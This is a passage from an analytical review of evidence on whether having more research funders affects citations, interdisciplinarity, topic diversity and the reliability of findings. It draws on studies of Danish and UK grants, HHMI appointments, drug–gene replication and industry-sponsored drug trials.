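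The ministry's papers were cited more during the war, mainly because Ukrainian researchers who also had a post abroad produced highly cited work. A foreign post can bring equipment, colleagues and money even when the acknowledgements list no foreign funder. The presence of a co-funder may therefore indicate international connections, but not very reliably.

### Interdisciplinary teams

Citations measure uptake, while interdisciplinarity is closer to idea diversity, since a team that combines several fields can draw on more methods and questions. In *Unpacking the connection between funding configurations and research teams' interdisciplinary practices*, Perruchas, Arias-Diaz-Faes and colleagues (2025) studied food science and renewable energy teams in Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands from 2009 to 2019. They identified each team's funders from acknowledgements and used its co-author network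 to measure how interdisciplinary the team was.

Perruchas and colleagues found that teams with more diverse funding were more interdisciplinary. This held for the number of funders, their type and where they came from. It also held for the variety, balance and disparity of the team's disciplines, the three properties Stirling uses to define diversity. Perruchas and colleagues argue that a team answering to several funders' priorities is more likely to work across disciplines.

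Their data follow teams over time, which is better than comparing unrelated papers because it can rule out fixed differences between teams. It is less useful for separating the effects of changes that happen together. Suppose a food chemist with a Danish grant starts working with a computer scientist who has a Dutch one. The new colleague brings the team a second funder and a second discipline, but neither funder encouraged the team to become interdisciplinary.

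This could be common. Aagaard and colleagues examined papers from the same three countries and two fields, over almost the same period. Of the papers with at least two acknowledgements, 99.3% had more than one author. Aagaard and colleagues distinguish "fusion", where the authors share funding, from "juxtaposition", where each uses their own. Acknowledgements usually do not state which author had which grant, so the data do not show which occurred. Funders could plausibly have made a team more interdisciplinary under fusion, but under juxtaposition a link between funders and disciplines would appear even if the funders had influenced no one.

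Research on infectious diseases gives some reason to doubt that funding in general encourages interdisciplinary work. *Integration vs segregation* used networks of correlations over time to compare funded and unfunded research on 36 diseases between 1995 and 2022, and found that the funded research was less interdisciplinary. This does not contradict Perruchas and colleagues, because they compared teams with different mixes of funding. A single grant may narrow a team's work, and several grants with different aims may partly undo the narrowing, but neither study tested this.

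### Federal and private money in the same group

Payroll records avoid some of the problems with acknowledgements, because they show what a group spent. *Money for Something* (Funk, Glennon and colleagues, 2019) used records from 26 American research institutions that together carry out about a third of federally supported university research. The records cover about 300,000 awards and 540,000 people, but they don't show who belonged to the same research group, so Funk and colleagues reconstructed the groups from the links between people and awards. Each group consisted of senior researchers who managed funding together and the staff it paid for.

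"Braided" funding combines money from different sources, in this study federal and non-federal. Most groups started with only federal money, but a substantial minority started with a mixture. Groups with braided funding were more likely to patent and less likely to publish than purely federal groups. Among the groups that patented, those with braided funding were more likely to produce disruptive inventions, which depart from existing lines of technology. When non-federal spending rose, groups employed fewer graduate students and postdocs, and groups that had started with a mixture cut back the most.

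These differences suggest that a new kind of funder can change what a group produces as well as how much. Companies often want patents and may restrict publication, while federal agencies often require grant holders to train young scientists. A field that adds private funders might therefore explore more applications but share less of what it finds and train fewer young scientists. To learn whether the funding source caused the differences, we would need to study researchers who switched from federal to private funding for reasons outside their control.

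Funk and colleagues also measured survival by whether groups won further grants, and found no significant difference. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that mixed funding makes a group more resilient. Groups can go for years without losing a funder, and the benefit of having another might appear only when they lose one.

The comparison between braided and purely federal funding is also about types of money, not the number of funders. A group with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy counts as purely federal, while a group with one federal grant and one company contract counts as braided.

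### Better funding or better teams

Most of these results could arise even if having several funders did not improve research. Large teams tend to have more funders because more people bring grants, and they may also get more citations. Gök and colleagues adjust for the number of authors, which is the easiest alternative explanation to deal with. They cannot adjust for how good a team is, because acknowledgements do not record it.

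A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all teams are good and half are ordinary. Good teams' papers get 20 citations each and ordinary teams' papers get 10, whoever funds them. Every team applies to four funders, and a good team has a 50% chance with each funder while an ordinary team has a 20% chance. Papers with one funder will then average 13.8 citations and papers with three 19.1, because about nine in ten of the three-funder papers come from good teams, compared with about four in ten of the one-funder papers. Adjusting for subject and team size would not remove this gap, which is larger than any of the differences Gök and colleagues found for variety.

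Their results contain a hint of this kind of selection, since less common categories of funding tended to go with more citations (r = −0.51). They suggest that funders who support fewer papers may be more selective, in which case some of the 26% to 49% advantage of privately funded papers comes from choosing good projects. They also acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with successful researchers attracting funders. Funk and colleagues similarly argue that the link earlier studies found between company money and academic productivity probably reflects companies' preference for productive researchers.

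Selection can also make the benefits look smaller than they are. *Evaluation in research funding agencies* compared the grant decisions of the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council with how the teams later performed. The council was less likely to fund teams with diverse knowledge and skills, even though these teams generally did better. If other funders share this bias, interdisciplinary teams will have fewer funders than they otherwise would, and Perruchas and colleagues may have underestimated the link they found.

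Even if several funders did cause more citations, the papers would not necessarily be more original. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) separates attention, which citations measure, from how far a paper redirects its field, which the disruption index measures. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Suppose two papers each have 80 citations, and R is 20 for both. If F is 60 and B is 20, D is 0.4. If F is 20 and B is 60, D is −0.4. A study that counts citations would treat the two papers as equal.

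Disruption also differs from novelty. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examined about 41 million papers and found that those with more unusual combinations of references tended to be less disruptive. Among 2,461 papers that existed in more than one version, disruption usually fell when a revision made the references more unusual. So the disruptive patents in Funk and colleagues' data are not evidence that mixed funding produces more novel work. The studies of citations and of interdisciplinary teams did not measure novelty.

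After adjustment for subject and team size, papers still receive roughly 13% to 29% more citations for each additional kind of public funder. This association is moderate, and differences in quality between teams could account for all of it. The link with interdisciplinary work is more relevant to idea diversity, but new co-authors who bring their own grants could explain that too. Of the papers that Aagaard and colleagues collected, 55% to 65% named one funder or none. For those papers, any benefit from funder diversity would have to come from different funders choosing different projects, and detecting that requires comparing topics across a whole field.

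## Studies of how concentrated funding shapes a field's topics

Madsen's thesis, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), compared topics in this way across two national research systems. The relevant chapter covers seven UK research councils and fifteen Danish funders, public and private, from 2005 to 2017. The abstract gives a total of 65,000 grants, but the samples in the analysis add up to 59,820, of which Madsen could match about 42,000 to publications.

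### Topics and money in Denmark and the UK

Funders label their grants in incompatible ways, so Madsen classified each grant by the papers that followed it. He used an existing map of science, in which an algorithm groups papers into topics according to which papers cite each other. The map has 3,999 topics in one version and 864 in a coarser one. For UK grants, he used the papers that grant holders reported as coming out of each grant. The Danish data lack this information, so he used everything the grant holder published in the four years after the award. He divided each grant's money among topics in proportion to the number of papers on each. If a £100,000 grant led to three papers on one topic and one on another, he assigned £75,000 to the first and £25,000 to the second.

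Madsen measured concentration as the share of money that went to the best-funded quarter of grant holders and of topics. The top quarter of grant holders received 82% of the money in Denmark and 77% in the UK. The top quarter of the 3,999 topics received about 79% in Denmark. When Madsen sorted the grants into about 250 disciplines instead, the top quarter received 88% in Denmark and 99% in the UK.

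These shares do not adjust for the number of researchers in each topic, which varies widely. Chance also contributes to the concentration, because there were only about three matched Danish grants per topic and a few grants were very large. By a rough calculation, if the funders had distributed these grants among the topics at random, the top quarter of topics would still have received between 50% and 70% of the money, depending on how many topics each grant covered.

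The two countries also spread money differently over topics. On the coarser map of 864 topics, the top quarter received 71% of the funding in Denmark and 89% in the UK, but on the finer map the UK's share was 76%, slightly below Denmark's. Madsen suggests the differences could arise because the Danish data include private foundations, many of which have narrow purposes written into their charters and may support different topics from public funders. This is the closest the study comes to comparing systems with different sets of funders, but two countries are too few for a firm conclusion. The UK data also leave out charities such as the Wellcome Trust, so British research funding as a whole may be less concentrated than these figures indicate.

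### Well-funded researchers and well-funded topics

Funders who keep choosing the same people may also keep funding the same topics, because researchers rarely change topics much. Madsen scored how much the topics of UK researchers' later grants overlapped with those of their first, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and the typical score was between 0.5 and 0.75. He also found that more than 80% of the best-funded 5% of UK researchers worked on at least one of the best-funded 5% of topics, compared with 22% of the worst-funded 5% of researchers.

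Part of this gap probably exists because well-funded researchers tend to publish more papers and so have more chances to touch a popular topic. If every paper has a 10% chance of falling in a top topic, a researcher with two papers has a 19% chance of working on one, and a researcher with sixteen has an 81% chance, even if their interests are identical. A very large grant can also push its own topic into the top 5%.

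Madsen writes in his abstract that funding concentration and thematic targeting lead to less topical diversity. In the discussion, he concedes that his analysis cannot establish causation and that influence probably runs in both directions.

### How similar funders' priorities are

The most useful part of the chapter for funder diversity is a test of whether different sources of money go to different topics. Madsen ranked the topics by the money they received from one source, then by the money they received from another, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. He compared private with public funders in Denmark, and targeted funding, where the funder names the topic in advance, with open funding, where researchers propose their own.

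| Level of detail | Private and public, Denmark | Targeted and open, Denmark | Targeted and open, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,999 topics | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 864 topics | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| About 250 disciplines | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Danish private and public funders largely agreed on which disciplines to fund but much less on which specific topics. At the finest level, a topic's rank with private funders accounted for only about 28% of the variation in its rank with public funders (a correlation of 0.53). This suggests that private funding adds some variety to the topics studied in Denmark.

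It is hard to say how much, because the correlations don't cleanly measure shared judgement. Large topics attract more money from every funder, which raises the correlations. The Danish method raises them further, because if a researcher wins a public grant and a private one in the same year, Madsen assigns the same papers, and so the same topics, to both, even if the grants paid for unrelated projects. But many of the 3,999 topics received only a handful of grants, and this noise lowers the correlations at the finest level.

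The overlap also varies by field. Among biomedical topics in Denmark, a topic that ranked one percentile higher in targeted funding ranked 0.59 percentiles higher in open funding. In mathematics and computer science, the difference was only 0.25 percentiles. Results from biomedicine, which dominates this literature, may therefore not apply to other fields.

Madsen blames the narrow range of topics partly on review panels that know little about what other panels support. He recommends that funders share an overview of what they fund and divide the work, for example through a national forum. Coordination could fill gaps, but it could also make funders less independent if they adopt each other's opinions.

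### Spreading money over more people

Researchers have studied how widely to spread money among recipients much more than how many funders a field should have. Aagaard and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on the first question. Supporters of concentrating funding argue that large groups can share expensive equipment, that fewer grants mean less administration, and that the most able scientists deserve most of the money. Supporters of spreading it more widely argue that large groups become inefficient and that reviewers cannot reliably identify the most promising projects in advance.

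Most of the 92 papers lean towards dispersal. Only 24 compared grant size with research performance, and most of these found that returns levelled off or diminished above a certain size, which varied by field and country. The apparent consensus is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because 28 are opinion pieces, editorials, comments or blog posts. Nearly half of the 92 papers cover medicine, and more than half focus on the United States or Canada.

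The review concerns recipients, so it is only indirectly relevant to the number of funders. Aagaard and colleagues excluded papers that mainly compare public with private funding, or competitive grants with block grants, though those papers would be most informative about different kinds of funder.

More funders would spread the money more widely only if they chose different people. A new foundation that supports scientists who already have several grants concentrates funding further. Madsen thinks this is part of how private priorities reach public funding, because private grants strengthen already successful groups, which then do better in public competitions.

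### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health called for applications on particular topics. He addressed the worry that a dominant funder could pull everyone towards its favourite topics, and found that this would be expensive. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists responded much more to calls close to their current work.

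In the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that it took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation. He describes a shift of that size as qualitatively small. These figures imply a usual budget of about $333,000 a year, so the extra money could instead support three more scientists who already work near the topic. The estimate comes from a model of scientists' decisions to apply, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

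More productive scientists seem to apply for targeted calls, which may more than make up for the extra cost, so Myers does not conclude that such calls waste money.

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied what happens to researchers' topics after they win a grant. Madsen's thesis contains an earlier version of the study with more detailed results. The sample was 10,475 grants in physics, engineering and bioscience from two UK councils, 900 of them targeted. For each recipient, they compared the mix of topics in papers from before the grant, papers the grant produced, and later papers. The table shows the average similarity between these mixes on a scale from 0 to 1.

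| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Open grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| From the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Recipients of targeted grants moved slightly further from their earlier topics than recipients of other grants did, but both groups mostly returned to those topics afterwards. When Madsen and Nielsen matched recipients on characteristics such as discipline, career age, citations and grant size, the gap between the groups during the grant was 0.084 in one statistical model and 0.055 in another. After the grant, it was about 0.02 in both. Targeted grants did not make recipients' work more diverse, as measured by an index that combines Stirling's variety, balance and disparity. The study included only researchers with grants, so it cannot show how much unfunded researchers would have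 moved.

Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than similar researchers who did not apply, but rejected applicants shifted at about the same rate as successful ones. Writing the application may have changed their plans, or they may have applied because they were already heading that way. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have fully separated these explanations.

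The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study of Norway and Switzerland, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, similarly found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic than open ones. Causal evidence is still scarce, and *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that most of it comes from the health sciences.

Targeted funding may also reduce the quality of research. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that researchers' work could have less impact when such funding draws them away from familiar areas.

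Together, these studies suggest that funders influence a field more by deciding who can continue than by changing what established scientists do. Madsen similarly argues that a funder's most effective tool is declining to fund a topic. That decision may end the work if the field has only one funder, but a researcher can try another if there are several that judge differently. The number of funders could therefore strongly affect whether unpopular topics survive, even if no funder can cheaply create popular ones.

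Funders can probably influence newcomers' choice of topic more easily than that of established researchers. Madsen cites research that links changes of topic to career moves such as starting a first postdoctoral job. The studies of established grant holders may therefore underestimate how much a funder that pays for many of a field's junior posts can influence its topics.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

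A single funder could in principle support varied work if it had the right rules. The best-known evidence on such rules comes from American biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, supports people rather than projects. In 2011 it typically appointed them for five years at a time, tolerated early failures and let them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually pay for a defined project over a shorter period, and renewal depends on results.

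Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI group and examined how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also changed their research keywords more, which suggests that they explored new subjects.

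They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, since a funder that merely picked better scientists should see fewer flops. But these scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the proportion that flopped hardly changed. The share of hits rose without the share of flops falling, which is some evidence of risk-taking, but weaker than the raw numbers suggest.

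HHMI may also have recognized promise in scientists that the weighting could not capture. Its appointments bring money and prestige as well as time, so the study cannot show which of these matters.

### Competitive and block funding in Japan

Japanese professors receive block funding through their universities and can also apply for competitive grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, asked researchers how their papers published between 2001 and 2006 had been funded. Their analysis covers 1,399 professors. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the researchers' own institutions. They measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals together.

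They expected competition to favour safe projects, but competitively funded papers were more novel on average. The difference was 0.35 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so it was small. It also depended on the researcher's status:

- Among associate and full professors, competitively funded papers scored 0.60 points higher than block-funded ones. Among assistant professors they scored 0.34 lower.
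- Among men, competitively funded papers scored 0.40 higher, and among women 0.55 lower.
- Researchers outside the seven most prestigious national universities gained less from competitive funding than those inside them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The result for women is fragile. Women led only 5% of the papers, and the difference between women and men lost statistical significance when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding in other ways.

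Wang and colleagues also tried to find out whether grant committees choose novel ideas or whether grants change what researchers do. If a project went as planned, the grant presumably did not change the idea, so any difference in novelty should come from selection. The overall advantage of competitive funding was about as large in these projects as in those that changed course, so it probably came from selection. For assistant professors, however, competitive funding looked much worse in projects that had changed course. This suggests that grants also constrained these researchers, perhaps because they felt they had to deliver what they had promised. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions.

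If these results are right, no single funding rule suits all researchers. Competitions seem to work well for senior researchers with unusual ideas, while junior researchers need some money that does not depend on persuading a panel. This supports using a mix of rules, which a single funder can do. Japan's education ministry, for example, supplied both the block funding and the largest competitive programme.

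The study does not completely separate the effect of funding rules from the effect of the number of sources, though. A project that got 70% of its money from the university and 30% from a grant counted as competitively funded, so many projects in that category had at least two sources. Some of their extra novelty could come from having more than one source.

### When a star scientist dies

Eminent scientists, like funders, can narrow a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared life-science subfields in which one of 452 eminent scientists had died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

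After a star scientist's death, the star's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published over 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Some outsiders apparently had good ideas for the subfield but stayed away while the star was alive.

The stars' direct control over grants and journals cannot explain most of the change, because few of them had sat on a committee that scores NIH proposals or edited a journal shortly before they died. Indirect control may explain some of it, since outsiders were less likely to enter a subfield if the star's surviving collaborators had influence over grants or journals.

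The NIH was the dominant funder of American biomedicine throughout the period, so these subfields took in new ideas without a change of main funder. A second funder with different reviewers could have brought the newcomers in earlier if they had stayed away because they expected the star's allies to reject their proposals. If they were deferring to the star, more money from elsewhere might have made little difference.

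### Rules, recipients and funders

There is better evidence on whether a funder's rules affect the kind of work researchers do than on whether the number of funders does. The HHMI and Japanese studies both compare researchers who worked under different rules in the same country at the same time, although the rules were not assigned at random. One funder could adopt several rules at once, but it may not want to. In the HHMI study, the more tolerant rule came from a separate organisation with its own money.

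It is fairly well established, at least in biomedicine, that larger grants to a recipient bring diminishing returns, but the effect of dispersing funding on research topics is not well established. The Danish rankings are the only evidence in this section that compares different funders' topics. They show how much existing funders' topics overlapped, but not what would happen if a funder joined or left. To learn that, researchers would need to track a field's topics before and after a large funder arrives or leaves.

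## Studies of whether independent work yields more reliable findings

More funders might also make a field's findings more reliable, if they pay for separate teams that check one another's claims. Some of the best evidence on separate teams comes from molecular biology, where researchers can compare thousands of published claims with one large set of automated experiments.

### Checking 51,292 claims about drugs and genes

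Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used a database of published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. They checked these claims against results from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed human cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how genes responded. L1000 had data on 51,292 of the claims, from 3,363 papers, and had typically tested each drug-gene pair under about 49 combinations of cell type, dose and duration.

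Danchev and colleagues combined these tests into a single score and counted a claim as replicated if the score pointed in the claimed direction. By this measure, 55.6% of the claims replicated, barely more than the 50.3% expected by chance. Of the 21,181 claims for which L1000 showed a consistent effect across conditions, 60.4% replicated. A failure to replicate doesn't prove that the original paper was wrong, because its experiments may have used a different tissue or dose.

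Most of the claims (89%) had support from only one paper. Among claims with a consistent L1000 effect, those with little support, nearly all from single papers, passed about 60% of the time, 19.0% better than chance. Claims with about seven supporting papers did 45.5% better than chance.

Two papers on the same claim were also more likely to agree on the direction of the effect if they had an author in common. They agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers with no common author, so separate teams disagreed about ten times as often.

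### How they scored independence

Danchev and colleagues tested whether overlapping teams agreed because they were right. They took the 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that had a consistent effect in L1000, and scored each one for social independence (whether its papers had different authors), methodological independence (different methods) and knowledge independence (different references).

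All three scores are calculated the same way. The overlap between two papers is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Independence is 1 minus the average overlap over all pairs of papers. Suppose three papers have four authors each, and two of the papers share two authors. Those two papers have six distinct authors between them, so their overlap is 2/6. The other two pairs have no overlap, so the average is 1/9 and social independence is 0.89.

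They also used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to measure centralisation, which is high when a few people wrote most of the papers on a claim. The coefficient can't distinguish two papers by exactly the same team from two papers with no authors in common, because both pairs score 0.

The table shows how strongly each measure alone predicted replication. Each odds ratio compares the highest score in the data with the lowest.

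| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1–59.3 |
| Social independence | 6.3 | 4.1–9.8 |
| Methodological independence | 6.3 | 3.4–11.5 |
| Knowledge independence | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

An odds ratio of 6.3 would raise a 50% chance of replication to 86%. But few real changes would move a claim from one extreme to the other. Moving it half as far would raise a 50% chance to about 72%.

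We also can't multiply these ratios together, because when Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, support and centralisation accounted for most of what the others had predicted. Centralised groups tended to use the same methods and cite the same work, so it is hard to tell which kind of independence matters. In another model, a claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

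The "communities" in the data are small. The 2,493 claims had 6,611 findings for or against them, fewer than three each on average, so most scores compare two or three papers. Each paper also supplied about five findings on average, but the models treat every claim as a separate observation. One faulty experiment could therefore distort the results for several claims, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

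### Do outside teams pick the sturdier claims?

Danchev and colleagues concluded that policies to encourage decentralised collaboration would make findings more robust. The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned this in a blog post, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*. He suspected that outside laboratories are more interested in repeating results that generalise. If so, claims that were already robust would attract more independent papers, and the independent work would not be what made them robust.

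Evans replied that outside laboratories cannot know in advance which claims are right. He thought it much more likely that laboratories refuse to publish results that contradict their own earlier ones. Danchev argued that if selection fully explained the findings, overlapping papers on fragile claims should often conflict, but they nearly always agree. He accepted that the findings show an association and do not establish a cause.

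Neither reply rules out selection. Suppose a drug raises a gene's activity in most cells but lowers it in the unusual cells that one laboratory keeps. The laboratory honestly publishes three papers reporting a decrease. Outside teams use ordinary cells and find an increase, so they add no support to the laboratory's claim, and L1000 also shows an increase. In the data, this looks like a claim with low independence that failed to replicate. But the outside teams did not need to foresee that failure, and the laboratory's papers agreed with each other because the drug does lower the gene's activity in its cells.

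Danchev and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by leaving out drugs and genes with no consistent effect in L1000 and adjusting for how much the remaining effects varied between conditions. Differences in how steady the effects were in those experiments therefore don't fully explain the link with independence. But the controls cannot show why an outside team took up a claim, or how many teams tried and published nothing.

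One of their own results suggests that some selection occurs, because the claims that other papers went on to confirm were better from the start. Claims that eventually gained strong support matched L1000 72.0% of the time, judged by the first paper on each, compared with 60.1% for claims that appeared in only one paper. But this compares repeated claims with unrepeated ones, so it doesn't show that outsiders choose better claims than insiders do.

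Independent teams would still be useful if Gelman is right. Readers could use their papers to judge which claims to trust, even if the papers had no effect on how many claims were true. In a field where everyone works together, readers would not have this evidence and could easily mistake repetition for confirmation.

### Independent institutions

Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans extended the work to claims about genes that regulate other genes, in a study first released as *Detecting signal from science* (2020). Two computer programs extracted the claims from paper abstracts, and the researchers again checked them against L1000. This time they also recorded whether papers came from the same institutions.

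Claims were less likely to be correct when their support came from overlapping authors, institutions and references, or when one research community had produced most of it. Neither the prestige of the institution nor the reputation of the journal made a difference to the predictions. Danchev and colleagues, by contrast, had found that claims in more prominent journals replicated more often.

Belikov and colleagues could also infer the direction of an effect more accurately when more communities had studied it. This result rests on a small sample, since four or more communities had studied only about 37 of the interactions. Interactions that more communities study probably also have more papers, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from having more evidence. Belikov and colleagues acknowledge that their observational data cannot support strong causal claims.

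They also found that claims were more accurate in areas where many researchers were studying related genes. So having several researchers work on the same problem seems to help, provided they work separately. This is in tension with idea diversity, because the more widely a field's teams spread across different ideas, the fewer there are to check each result.

### A competition policy for science

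Belikov and colleagues suggest that the NIH could favour new studies by teams that are independent of earlier ones, and *Detecting signal from science* recommends dispersing biomedical funding instead of giving it to centralised consortia. In a commentary on their work, Amaral (2022) raises the possibility of capping the funding that one researcher can control and limiting how long someone can receive funding for the same line of research. These proposals all concern the recipients of funding, and a single funder could adopt all of them.

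Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, propose a more general "competition policy" for science. They argue that scientists need to understand and trust one another's work to build on it, and that they gain this trust by sharing methods, data and collaborators. But the more they share, the less their agreement counts as evidence.

Duede and Evans want a body that would advise research funders on keeping approaches distinct, much as governments block some company mergers to keep markets competitive. It could be a new agency, a function within existing agencies or a network of researchers who give advice when asked. It would aim to have independent teams assess important facts and to have critical research initiatives proceed from several directions. They think the first step is to measure how much researchers depend on one another.

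Such a policy would have drawbacks. Danchev and colleagues note that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones because they require less information and coordination, and Duede and Evans expect some sponsors to resent the constraint. A central adviser could also make funders' choices more alike. Duede and Evans don't estimate how much the policy would improve reliability. Despite the comparison with mergers, the policy would mostly change how existing funders choose projects and would not add new funders.

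### When the sponsor wants a particular answer

Separate teams can still be biased in the same direction if their funders want the same result. Drug trials provide the most evidence on this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

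Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

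Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies pay for trials of better drugs. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials against Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

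Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective relative to its comparators when its maker was involved. Unpublished trials explained most of the gap, and the gap shrank after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Companies also tended to fund better drugs and choose weaker comparators, so comparisons that don't account for these choices overstate the effect of sponsorship.

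The effect was 39% when Oostrom compared industry trials with unsponsored ones, but 83% when she compared industry trials with one another. In the second comparison, each company had a reason to favour its own drug. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports a similar pattern in industry-funded statin trials. The odds of a favourable result were about 20 times as high when the test drug's maker funded the trial, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 93.

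Two rival drug companies are independent funders by most definitions, and having both lowers the Herfindahl index. Their trials can still be biased in opposite directions. A reader who sees both sets of trials at least learns that the answer is disputed, which would be harder to discover if one company had funded them all.

Other comparisons of similar trials found smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall, but trials whose funder had probably influenced the work exaggerated benefits by 12% on average. Preliminary results from a larger project, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), suggest that commercially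 funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10% overall. A sponsor's control over design, analysis and publication may therefore matter more than its money. The same concern applies to organisations that evaluate AI models if their funders own shares in AI companies.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing trials with one kind of funder to trials with several. Among highly cited trials, 92.1% of the 303 funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.2% of the 106 funded by industry and other sources. A public co-funder might restrain a company, but COVID-19 trials may explain part of the difference, because they were less often funded by industry alone and less often favoured the sponsor. The study also doesn't show whether the number of funders matters,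 because an "industry only" trial can be funded by several companies.

### From independent teams to independent funders

None of these studies measured the number of funders in a field. Danchev, Belikov and their colleagues measured whether teams were independent, and the studies of drug trials measured whether sponsors had an interest in the result. The findings about independent teams apply to funder diversity only if a field with more independent funders will also have more independent teams testing the same claims.

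One reason to expect independent work to yield more reliable findings is that a second funder may be willing to check work that the first would rather extend. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that researchers are less likely to start projects that do not fit a dominant funder's priorities. Those projects could include attempts to overturn results the funder has already backed.

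But funder diversity is only loosely linked to independent checking. New funders might choose the same researchers as existing funders, as Danish funders often did, or prefer new topics to repeating other people's experiments. A single funder can also pay for independent checks. L1000 was an NIH programme, and it tested a literature that the NIH had presumably helped to fund.

Even if independence makes findings more likely to replicate, the benefit of new funders could be modest. If they raised social independence by a tenth of the range that Danchev and colleagues observed, the odds of replication would rise by about 20%, which would raise a 60% chance to 64%.

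The argument for adding sponsors assumes that the new ones have different interests. This is quite plausible when a public agency joins a drug company, but much less so when the new sponsor is another company selling the same drug. Even a public agency may need to give less weight to company-funded work, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

Researchers could test the premise about teams fairly easily, because Danchev and colleagues published their data and code, and many of the papers presumably name their funders. The test would score the overlap between funders in the same way as the overlap between authors, then check whether claims with separate funders replicate more often when the teams are equally independent. The result would concern funders directly, though selection would still be a problem.

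## Natural experiments in which funding stopped

The studies so far mostly compared researchers whose funding differed for reasons that could also have affected their work. A natural experiment avoids much of this problem because an outside event or rule changes funding for some researchers but not for comparable ones. For example, a grant may arrive late because Congress was slow to pass a budget, which has little to do with the scientist waiting for it.

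Researchers have studied funding interruptions ranging from a few months' delay in one grant to the collapse of a superpower's science budget. None of these events changed only the number of funders in a field, but they show what happens to people and projects when a funder stops paying, which is what matters for resilience.

### Late grants in biomedical laboratories

The NIH's main grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, usually runs for four or five years, and the scientist then has to renew it. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the money can arrive late, because Congress seldom passes a budget by the start of the fiscal year and the NIH sometimes holds back grants until it knows how much it can spend.

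*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used spending records from 31 American universities to measure the effects of these delays. It compared labs that waited more than 30 days for an R01 renewal with labs that waited less. It included only grants that the NIH renewed within the fiscal year in which they expired, so every lab eventually got its money. Tham tracked each lab's spending from all its NIH grants for a year before and a year after the expiry date, and analysed labs with one R01 separately from labs with several.

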